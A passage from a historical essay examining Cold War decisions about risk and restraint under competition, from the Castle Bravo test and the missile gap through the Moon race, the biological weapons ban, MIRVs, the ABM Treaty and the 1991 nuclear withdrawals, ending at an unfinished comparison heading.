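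The designers had misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They counted on the lighter form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the heavier form, lithium-7, as practically inert, though it made up more than half of the bomb's lithium. But the fast neutrons from fusion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium, which fused and gave off more neutrons.

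Radioactive ash fell over thousands of square miles. It reached the people of Rongelap and other atolls, American weathermen on Rongerik, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 nautical miles from the explosion. One fisherman died that September. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission told the public that there were no burns and that everyone was well. It later widened the danger zone to a radius of 450 miles.

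Haste may explain part of this. York notes that the designers began work on Bravo before they had seen the results of Mike. Nobody had properly measured how lithium-7 behaves when fast neutrons hit it, although the weapon's yield depended on it. The test series had been postponed until the spring of 1954 on the advice of Los Alamos, but the purpose was to produce better weapons. A slower programme might have made the same mistake, because the assumption about lithium-7 seemed too safe to check. The decision to fire is harder to excuse, because the wind forecasts had worsened overnight and the commanders went ahead anyway. Waiting for better wind would have taken days, and clearing a wider area perhaps weeks, when the Soviets were still twenty months from testing a comparable bomb.

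### The missile gap

American officials didn't know about those twenty months, and within a few years many of them believed the United States had fallen behind. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. Senator John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he couldn't make much of his evidence public because it came from secret flights over Soviet territory.

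Photographs from the first spy satellites settled the matter. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies still jointly estimated the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September they reduced this to between 10 and 25, which was more than the true number, and they expected no marked increase in the months ahead.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, describes the effect in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). That August the head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, believed that the Soviets had about a thousand missiles. In September Ellsberg learned that they had four, compared with about forty American ones. He told his RAND colleagues that there was a missile gap of ten to one in America's favour. By his account, they responded with silence and changed little about their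 work. He thought the news should have changed a great deal, because a country planning a surprise attack would have hurried to build missiles while it was ahead in rocketry, and the Soviet Union had not.

This is one man's recollection, written more than fifty years later, but the build-up is on record. Kennedy had already sped it up in the spring of 1961. After the September estimate, Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some White House advisers wanted fewer, and the Air Force wanted many more. The American stockpile rose from about 22,000 warheads in 1961 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967.

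McNamara explained the American missile build-up in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. The Soviets had few missiles in 1961, but they had the factories to build many more, so he had insured against that possibility. With better information about their plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

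Before September 1961, American leaders could not have knowingly given up any of their missile lead for the sake of caution, because they didn't believe they had one. Once satellite pictures showed that they did, officials justified the same missiles by what the Soviets might build later, which counting existing missiles could not rule out. Bureaucratic and political pressure also kept the build-up going, since the production lines were already running and Kennedy had promised to close the missile gap.

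### The pause in testing

Eisenhower entered the period's one real pause believing that the United States was ahead. In February 1955 he still saw nothing to gain from a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. By August 1956, according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*'s *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones, and Eisenhower remarked to Strauss that the country could therefore accept a ban.

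The Bravo test had made fallout a public issue around the world, and pressure to stop testing grew when the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would halt its own tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets did the same. Both sides rushed to finish their tests before the deadline, and the Americans carried out 37 in the last seven weeks. The Soviets tested twice more in early November. After that neither country exploded a nuclear weapon until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

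So the United States gave up nearly three years of testing while it was ahead, partly because of a recognised danger. But Eisenhower's science advisers had also told him that a halt would preserve an American advantage that further tests by both sides would erode. A mutual pause like this sets the leader back much less than stopping alone. It can even protect the lead, which may be why this one was possible.

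The end of the testing moratorium is the best evidence for Nitze's worry. Soviet scientists had prepared a large test series while diplomats were talking in Geneva, and on 30 October 1961 they set off a bomb of about fifty megatons, the largest ever. The American laboratories were less ready, although they resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test. The Soviets gained experience with very large bombs, but the United States kept its lead in numbers and in most kinds of weapon. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. It relied on detection from outside, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed fourteen years earlier, but by then both sides had the hydrogen bomb, which Fermi and Rabi had hoped to prevent.

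### Locks and safer bombs

The pause also made another kind of caution harder. Weapons designers wanted to be sure that a fire or crash could not set off a nuclear explosion, and they would ordinarily have tested for this. During the moratorium, Eisenhower let Los Alamos check existing designs for this danger through a series of experiments with almost no nuclear yield.

The early atomic bombs were fairly safe from accidental nuclear explosions, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until the aircraft was on its way. In the later 1950s the military replaced them with sealed weapons that were ready at all times. This would save minutes in a war, but it made every accident more dangerous. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way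 down. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

Theft and unauthorised use were a separate worry. Fred Iklé at RAND had recommended coded locks in 1958. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, guarded by one young American sentry. Sandia built a lock that kept a weapon from arming without the right code, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. The locks cost little compared with the weapons. Commanders objected because a lock might fail, or the code might not arrive, when they needed to fire. The Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own weapons into the 1970s, and the Navy's missile submarines had none until the 1990s.

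Protection against accidents took about as long. In the early 1970s Sandia developed switches that would isolate a bomb's firing circuit in a crash and parts that would fail safely in a fire. In 1974 one of its vice-presidents, Glenn Fowler, urged the government to refit or retire the older weapons on alert aircraft. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. The Secretary of Defense did not take the most worrying of the old ones, a short-range missile, off alert bombers until 1990. In the 1980s the Navy turned down a less sensitive explosive for its new submarine warhead because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

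## The race to the Moon, 1957 to 1972

Soviet designers had built their first intercontinental missile, the one that started the American fear of a missile gap, to carry a heavy hydrogen bomb. As a result, it could also lift more into orbit than any American rocket. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, it carried a dog into orbit. In 1958 the United States set up a civilian space agency, NASA, and began Project Mercury to put a man in space.

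The danger in this race fell mostly on the astronauts. That makes it a less demanding test of leaders than the hydrogen bomb, but the evidence is often better because engineers described and debated the risks before the flights.

### One more test before Shepard

On 31 January 1961 NASA launched a chimpanzee called Ham on a Redstone, the modified army missile due to carry the first American astronaut next. The rocket went too fast, and according to *MR-2*, an account of the flight, Ham reached a height of 157 miles instead of the planned 115 and endured almost 3 g more than intended on the way down. His capsule landed about 60 miles from the nearest recovery ship and took on some 800 pounds of seawater, but he came out in good condition.

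Engineers blamed a small valve that had let the fuel pumps run too hard. Robert Gilruth's group, which ran Project Mercury, thought that repairs and ground tests were enough and was ready to fly a man. Wernher von Braun, whose team in Alabama was responsible for the rocket, insisted on another flight with nobody aboard. His own engineers estimated that an astronaut would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving, and they doubted that the recent faults would have endangered one. But Gilruth's group had made a rule that no one would fly until every responsible party was satisfied, and von Braun's team still wanted to test seven changes to the rocket.

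NASA's leaders agreed to the extra Redstone flight in the last week of February. The delay made them nervous, although the race seemed less urgent because two of the three known Soviet tests of a crew capsule had failed. The extra Redstone flew on 24 March and came down within five miles of the planned distance. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Alan Shepard made a fifteen-minute suborbital flight on 5 May. AmericaSpace's *We Had ‘Em By the Short Hairs* (2016) quotes Shepard's complaint: "We had 'em by the short hairs, and we gave it away!" NASA also says the delay let the Soviet Union capture the headlines.

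This is an unusually clear case of people in a race giving up time for safety. They were worried about a specific fault and chose to wait, although most of the organisation was ready to go. The extra test took about six weeks. If Shepard had flown on 24 March, he would have beaten Gagarin by nineteen days, which was the whole of the American lead.

The example is weaker because NASA didn't know it had a nineteen-day lead. The Soviet Union kept its launch dates secret, so NASA was risking first place rather than knowingly giving it up. Shepard also might not have been able to fly in March. Technicians were still reworking his capsule's control jets in the first week of April, and *Operations*, a history of the Mercury flights, puts the capsule's technical readiness at 2 May. Even if Shepard had flown first, the Soviet Union would still have had the greater achievement of putting the first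 person in orbit. John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, did so ten months after Gagarin.

On the morning of Gagarin's flight, NASA's administrator, James Webb, promised on television that nobody would rush Project Mercury. Two days later his managers decided that the next test of the larger Atlas rocket, planned as a long arc over the Atlantic, should attempt a full orbit. The Atlas failed to turn towards the horizon, and a safety officer blew it up 40 seconds after launch. The rocket carried only a dummy astronaut, and NASA still completed its checks before Shepard flew. The politicians were in more of a hurry, and on 25 May President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

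### Three men in a one-man cabin

The Soviet government took more than three years to adopt a Moon landing as its own goal. Meanwhile it tried to keep its lead in public achievements. By early 1964 NASA was preparing Gemini, a two-man spacecraft that could change its orbit and stay up for two weeks. The Soviet equivalent, Soyuz, would not be ready that year, so somebody in the leadership ordered Sergei Korolev, the chief spacecraft designer, to fit three men into Vostok, the one-man capsule Gagarin had flown in.

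In *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi (2000) found conflicting evidence about whose idea this was. Many accounts blame the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev's son blamed Korolev, who badly wanted to stay first. In his diary, Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of the cosmonauts, described Korolev as bewildered by the order.

Korolev's engineers objected too. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the designers, recalled that they argued it would be unsafe and they should wait for Soyuz. Korolev then promised one of the three seats to an engineer from the design bureau. The engineers produced some sketches a few days later, and Feoktistov flew in October.

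The new version, called Voskhod, had no room for pressure suits or ejection seats. RussianSpaceWeb's *Designing Voskhod* explains that engineers trusted the cabin to hold its air because it had done so almost flawlessly on earlier flights, but the air force fiercely resisted giving up the suits. A rocket to pull the capsule clear of a failing launcher was not ready in time. Korolev's written plan said that rescuing the crew in the first 25 to 44 seconds of flight would be "difficult", while Siddiqi calls it "impossible".

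Korolev took some precautions, though he wasn't willing to wait for a safer spacecraft. His engineers added a second braking rocket, because the cabin had air for only about a day and a crew stuck in orbit would have died. In September they dropped an old capsule from an aircraft to test the new landing system, and it smashed into the ground because the parachute hatch jammed. Korolev delayed the launch for weeks to fix the hatch, repeated the drop successfully and sent up an empty Voskhod for a day. The crew flew on 12 October 1964 and landed safely the next day.

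Soviet leaders thought they were ahead, at least in the eyes of the public, and they pushed on to protect that lead despite dangers their own experts had described. As a result, they lost much of it. The Voskhod programme took people and time away from Soyuz, and Siddiqi judges that it derailed Soviet crewed spaceflight for two years. A second Voskhod flight, in March 1965, gave the Soviet Union the first spacewalk. No cosmonaut flew again until April 1967, and by then the American Gemini programme had made ten crewed flights and practised the rendezvous and docking that a Moon landing would need.

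The early Soyuz crews also made a habit of taking off and landing in ordinary clothing instead of pressure suits. In June 1971, three men died returning from a space station when a valve opened and let out their air. After that, Soviet crews wore suits for launch and landing, which meant leaving one of the three seats empty for the rest of the decade.

### The Apollo 1 fire

At the start of 1967 the United States was clearly ahead. NASA planned to launch the first crew of Apollo, its Moon landing programme, on 21 February. On 27 January, a fire broke out inside the spacecraft during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad, killing all three crew members, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee.

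NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't open it once the fire had raised the pressure. The inquiry never found out what started the fire, but it thought a small electrical fault was the most likely cause. BTW Media lists the conditions the inquiry identified, including the sealed oxygen cabin, a great deal of flammable material, exposed wiring and poor arrangements for escape and rescue. The test's planners had not classed it as hazardous. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, this seemed the key finding to the launch site's safety office, because it explained why the usual emergency precautions were missing.

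A Senate committee, whose findings NASA reprints, noted that oxygen fires were already extensively documented. It concluded that years of using pure oxygen without a fire had led to "overconfidence and complacency". *Fortune* magazine, quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Source Notes*, wrote in 1969 that NASA had in effect approved the design fault.

Kennedy's deadline made matters worse. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after delivery. This strongly suggests that the project was rushed, which probably helps explain the poor wiring. Haste is a weaker explanation for the pure oxygen, which NASA had chosen years earlier, against the manufacturer's advice, because a two-gas system would be heavier and more complicated and might suffocate the crew if it failed. NASA's managers had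 considered safety, but mostly safety in space, and had also rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident.

NASA did not fly another crew for more than twenty months, until Apollo 7 on 11 October 1968. In that time it fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA (1968) reported that it had also reviewed the whole programme and its management.

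The United States was ahead throughout the pause and stayed ahead. But NASA could hardly have sent another crew up in the same spacecraft, so the decision is weak evidence of whether its leaders would have stopped without a disaster. The pause also set the program back by less than twenty months, because work continued on two vehicles that Apollo still needed. The Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon, first flew in November 1967, and the lunar module, the craft that would land them there, first flew in January 1968, without a crew.

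### Soyuz 1

In March 1967 Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste, and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Vladimir Komarov, who had commanded the first Voskhod, died in Soyuz 1 less than seven weeks later.

All three attempts to fly Soyuz without a crew had gone wrong. In November 1966 the first spacecraft failed to orient itself for its return and was lost. In December the second never left the ground, and an explosion wrecked the launch pad. In February 1967 the third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* calls another flight without a crew the natural next step. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over the design bureau after Korolev's death, asked the designers whether to make one, and most recommended putting a crew on board.

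The Soviets planned to launch Komarov in one Soyuz and three men in another the next day. The two craft would dock, and two of the three would cross to Komarov's in spacesuits. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight around May Day in the fiftieth anniversary year of the revolution, and an empty test capsule would not have given them one.

Technical staff reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft before the launch, according to The Space Review. Kamanin told a government commission in March that he was fully confident. On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he was not, though he saw no strong enough reason to object. Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, leaving him short of power, and two of his steering sensors stopped working. Mission control cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. His main parachute jammed in its container,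 the reserve tangled with a small parachute that was still attached, and he hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

According to The Space Review, the official inquiry found that air pressure from the cabin had squeezed the parachute container. None of the earlier flights could have exposed this weakness, because two of the spacecraft never reached the point of opening a parachute and a hole in the third's heat shield had let the pressure even out. Many engineers privately preferred another explanation, that a factory mistake had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. On either account the second Soyuz had the same defect, so if Komarov's solar panel had opened, four men would probably have died. At least three senior people had objected to the launch, but none because of the parachute. One more flight without a crew would very likely have revealed the problem, even though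 four drop tests had missed it.

The Soviet managers knew they were behind, and falling behind had made them less careful. After the fatal crash of Soyuz 1 in 1967, they waited eighteen months before flying another crew, about as long as NASA waited after the Apollo 1 fire.

Webb asked publicly whether full cooperation between the two countries could have saved the lives already lost, but Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* notes that the desire to compete was still stronger. Webb did not know that a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had burned to death in March 1961 in a test chamber full of oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union kept the death secret until the 1980s. News of it might have made NASA examine its own cabin more carefully, although NASA already had plenty of reports of oxygen fires and did not act on them.

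### Apollo 8

In the summer of 1968 the lunar module was running late. NASA had planned to test it in orbit around the Earth on the second crewed Apollo flight. In August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, suggested leaving it behind and sending the crew around the Moon and back that December if Apollo 7 went well. The flight would test navigation and communications at that distance without waiting for the module.

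The Soviet Union was preparing a similar flight. American analysts had been following the Soviet lunar programme in satellite photographs since 1963 (Day and Siddiqi, *The Moon in the crosshairs*). In April 1968 the CIA judged that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon late that year, though 1969 was more likely. Such a flight would have been much easier than a landing, but much of the public might have thought the race was over. In September an unmanned Soviet craft, Zond 5, carried two tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive.

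It is hard to say how much this mattered to NASA. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled being told that the CIA expected a Soviet attempt before the end of the year. But Low made his proposal a month before Zond 5 flew, and the lunar module's delay and Kennedy's deadline were reason enough to make it. The intelligence probably helped persuade senior officials who would otherwise have thought the plan too bold.

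The plan for Apollo 8 was bold. The Saturn V had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart, which it would have to do to send a crew to the Moon. Engineers found the causes and tested their repairs on the ground. In October, Apollo 7 tested the spacecraft for eleven days and fired its main engine eight times. On Apollo 8, that engine would have to fire behind the Moon, out of radio contact, for the crew to return home.

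In 1961 von Braun demanded another unmanned flight after Ham's rocket ran too fast. In 1968 he supported putting men on the next Saturn V, although the last one had performed much worse than Ham's rocket, and remarked that once NASA had decided to do so it hardly mattered how far they went. He had some grounds for this, since his engineers understood the faults well and a Saturn V was far too expensive to use up lightly. But Kennedy's deadline was now sixteen months away, and the first Mercury flight had faced no such deadline.

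Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 without a lunar module, circled the Moon ten times and returned safely. The risk of flying without one became easier to see in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon. The crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed everyone on board.

NASA had time to wait. In November 1968 the next Soviet craft to go around the Moon, Zond 6, lost its cabin air on the way back and crashed, and Soviet managers never put a crew on a Zond. The rocket they needed for a landing failed on its first launch, in February 1969, and destroyed its launch pad on its second, in July. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July, with more than five months of Kennedy's decade left. NASA could probably have fitted another test of the Saturn V into that time. But nobody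 at NASA could know this in 1968, and its managers used the American lead to get further ahead.

### The cancelled landings

NASA planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20, and flew seven, the last of which returned in December 1972. It cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 and two more missions that September. Apollo 13 nearly killed its crew between the two announcements, so the September cancellations could be read as a sign that NASA had become more cautious after winning the race.

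The dates suggest that NASA cancelled the later Apollo missions mainly because of money. Its budget had been falling since 1966, as the war in Vietnam grew more expensive, and in August 1968 Webb stopped further production of the Saturn V, almost a year before the first landing. NASA dropped Apollo 20 three months before the explosion on Apollo 13, because it wanted to use the rocket to launch a space station. When it cancelled two more missions, it was facing another cut from Congress.

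Safety played some part. Gilruth, whose group had been ready to fly in 1961, later said he had argued for stopping because NASA was sure to lose a crew if it went on. In 1971 President Nixon considered cancelling the last two flights, partly because he feared an accident before the 1972 election, and Apollo 17 flew a month after the vote. Budget officials had doubts about the September cancellations, which saved only about $40 million in the first year because NASA had already built the rockets. With so little money to be saved, fear of losing a crew may have helped to tip the decision.

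NASA also took more time between flights. After Apollo 13 it redesigned the oxygen tanks, added a spare one and waited more than nine months before the next launch. It had sent three crews to the Moon in the seven months from May to November 1969, when Kennedy's deadline was close. By 1970 NASA had no deadline and no rival close enough to overtake it, so the delay risked only the schedule.

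## Weapons that a leader gave up or refused to give up, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. That month, American and Soviet diplomats were meeting in Helsinki to discuss limits on nuclear missiles, but Nixon had forbidden his delegation to bring up the newest American weapon, a missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. The later decisions to limit missile defence in 1972 and to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 help to explain why he gave up one weapon and protected the other.

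### Biological weapons

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme when it was 25 years old and, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, at the height of its success. After extensive tests on land and at sea, the army calculated that it could mount a large-scale attack. Officials knew much less about what the Soviet Union could do.

American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam created much of the pressure to change US policy on chemical and biological weapons. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes how petitions from scientists, one with 5,000 signatures, and public anger over open-air tests of nerve agent added to the criticism from abroad. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered several agencies to review the whole policy.

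Nixon's science advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, were unpredictable, stored badly and were of little use on a battlefield. The weapons also had little value as a threat, since the United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", but it wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent. In his formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (reprinted by the Office of the Historian), Nixon told officials to stop treating chemical and biological weapons as a single category.

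Officials also worried about who else might build such weapons. In 1964 the CIA had reported that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and had little to gain from proving that a cheap alternative worked.

Nixon gave a third reason in his speech, that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. This was a specific danger, but it's doubtful that it influenced him much. He left the decision out of his memoirs and was dismissive in private about the treaty that followed. Bidgood and Revill conclude that he saw the matter as military and political rather than ethical, and had little to lose. The United States still made a real sacrifice, destroying its whole stockpile over the next three years without waiting for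 other countries and keeping only defensive research. The Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal called it the one item of true disarmament since the Second World War.

In April 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and many other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

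This is the clearest case so far of a leader stopping while its rival carried on and overtook it. But the Soviet programme was decades old by 1969 and would probably have continued whatever Nixon did. Ken Alibek, one of its managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. The United States lost the ability to retaliate in kind, which it had already decided it didn't need. The greater harm was that a dangerous programme grew for almost twenty years while other governments thought the convention had dealt with the problem.

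### Missiles with several warheads

President Johnson had authorised the new missiles in January 1965. Their warheads were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States had stopped building land-based long-range missiles at 1,054, and MIRVs allowed it to double or triple the number of warheads without adding missiles. They were originally meant to overwhelm the defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

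The danger was that MIRVs would give an advantage to whoever attacked first. If two countries have a thousand missiles each, with one warhead apiece, an attacker must use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. With three accurate warheads on each, one missile can destroy three others in their silos, along with the nine warheads they carry. In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to fire early.

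A ban on MIRVs had to come before either side had tested them enough to rely on them, because after that the other side could never be sure they hadn't been deployed. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but they couldn't count the warheads inside a finished missile. The Americans made their first test on 16 August 1968, and by June 1969 they had made seven, with 21 more planned over the following year. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls Nixon's first months in office a unique chance to stop.

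Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency and would lead the American delegation, proposed that both countries stop where they were. Each could already survive an attack and retaliate. A freeze would halt the Soviet missile build-up and, by freezing Soviet defences, remove the main reason for MIRVs. His agency estimated that by 1978 the Soviets might have eight warheads on each of their largest missiles. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, enough to threaten the whole American land-based force. Two of Kissinger's own aides came to support the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that a halt in testing meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

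Nixon wouldn't let Smith propose the freeze. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt to new deployments, so in April 1970 the White House offered a ban on MIRVs that it expected Moscow to reject. The American offer prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. Under these terms, the United States, which was close to finishing its tests, could have stockpiled the warheads, while the Soviet Union could never have developed any. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that required no inspectors and allowed testing, which would have let them catch up. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), the American conditions also included dismantling early-warning radars. Nixon's outside advisers on arms control, led by the lawyer John McCloy, had told him that American intelligence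 could monitor a ban without inspectors.

The case for MIRVs was stronger than these tactics suggest. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks, and Congress was unwilling to fund more American ones. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible answer. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) also quotes William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, who thought that letting MIRVs go ahead had damaged American security. But Hyland doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defence, and then won Soviet agreement too. Moscow never received a fair offer, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted one.

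The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, although Kieninger gives the date as 1971 or 1972. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began testing in the summer of 1973, five years after the Americans, and deployed their first MIRVs in 1974. They were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

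By March 1973 Kissinger was warning that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to stop testing land-based MIRVs while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it. The American lead in MIRVs had also turned out to be worth less than he hoped, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier warheads. An official history by the US Department of Defense says that a couple of hundred of them, if accurate, could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles. When Kissinger suggested letting the Soviets have more missiles in exchange for an American advantage in MIRVs, James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, dismissed the idea out of hand.

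In November 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed that each could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. At a press briefing on 3 December, Kissinger said he should have given more thought to "the implications of a MIRVed world" when the decision on MIRVs was made. Michael Krepon, who wrote both Arms Control Wonk articles, doesn't believe this was candid. In July 1970 Kissinger had told Nixon in a memorandum that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. So the White House pressed its advantage knowing the danger. The United States lost most of its lead in about four years, and it had no MIRV programme left to trade for Soviet restraint.

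### The limits on missile defence

Many people who wanted to ban MIRVs also wanted to ban anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. A country that trusted this defence might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Kissinger told senators that a defence able to blunt the other side's retaliation would be extremely dangerous.

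The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the mid-1960s. Johnson proposed a freeze on both missiles and defences, and in June 1967 he pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to start talks. Kosygin kept changing the subject, because the Soviets wanted to catch up in missiles before negotiating. Johnson then approved a limited American missile defence. Nixon redesigned it in 1969 to protect missile silos, and it survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie.

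By then the Soviets were keen to limit missile defences. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) suggests that avoiding a race in defences was a powerful reason for them to enter the talks. When the Americans proposed in April 1970 that each side defend only its capital, the Soviets quickly agreed. In December they formally offered to settle defences first and leave offensive missiles for later. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* points out that this would have let them continue modernising their missiles. Kissinger refused to separate the two because he wanted to use the defence agreement to slow the Soviet missile build-up. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator asked about banning ABMs completely, and Nixon turned that down too.

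The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, and a later amendment cut this to one. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* gives the limit as 100 launchers in a single area and says each side would use its own satellites and other equipment to check that the other complied. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

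It's hard to say which country was ahead in missile defence. The Soviets had built a system first, but the Americans probably had better technology and certainly had more money. In any case, the United States gave up little that worked. MIRVs could overwhelm any defence of the time, and Congress had nearly cancelled the American system.

Supporters of the treaty had expected each side to need fewer warheads once defences were limited. But the Pentagon found another use for MIRVs, hitting Soviet missiles in their silos, and both arsenals grew past 10,000 warheads. *Foundation for the Future*, a book written as the two countries were finishing a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, argues that the limit on defences made those reductions possible. That is plausible, but the reductions came almost twenty years after the limit and under very different leaders.

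The ABM Treaty lasted until President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. Burr (2001) writes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the administration considered a national missile defence essential to protecting the country.

### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but US President George H. W. Bush and his advisers worried about who had controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal during it. They were especially worried about tactical weapons, the smaller warheads meant for battlefields and ships.

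On 27 September Bush announced on television that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and eliminate all those launched from the ground. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but said he would go ahead whether or not it did. His staff had given Gorbachev a summary that morning, and the two presidents had spoken by phone before the broadcast.

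Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures, and some that went further. Many of his officials had doubted that the American offer was sincere. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's overriding concern was control of the tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where Soviet authority was breaking down. The measures would also save about 11 billion roubles, according to a Soviet official, which was a large part of the military budget. The exchange took eight days, while the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July had taken about nine years to negotiate.

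By 1991 the United States was ahead in nearly every way that mattered, although the Soviet Union had more tactical warheads. Bush had recognised a specific danger, most of which lay in the Soviet arsenal. He in effect gave up American weapons so that Gorbachev would have a reason to lock up Soviet ones.

Bush didn't give up much. The Navy had already been considering removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War had just shown how much precise conventional weapons could do, and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July. Staff under Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, thought the forward-based weapons were essential for reassuring allies, but Bush had made it clear that he meant to go ahead.

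Corin stresses in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were only political and that neither side could verify them. Russia didn't adopt every measure Bush had suggested, and it still has far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, with no treaty limiting them. Under the pledges, the two countries nevertheless removed thousands of warheads from ships and army units while the Soviet government was collapsing.

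### Comparing the four decisions

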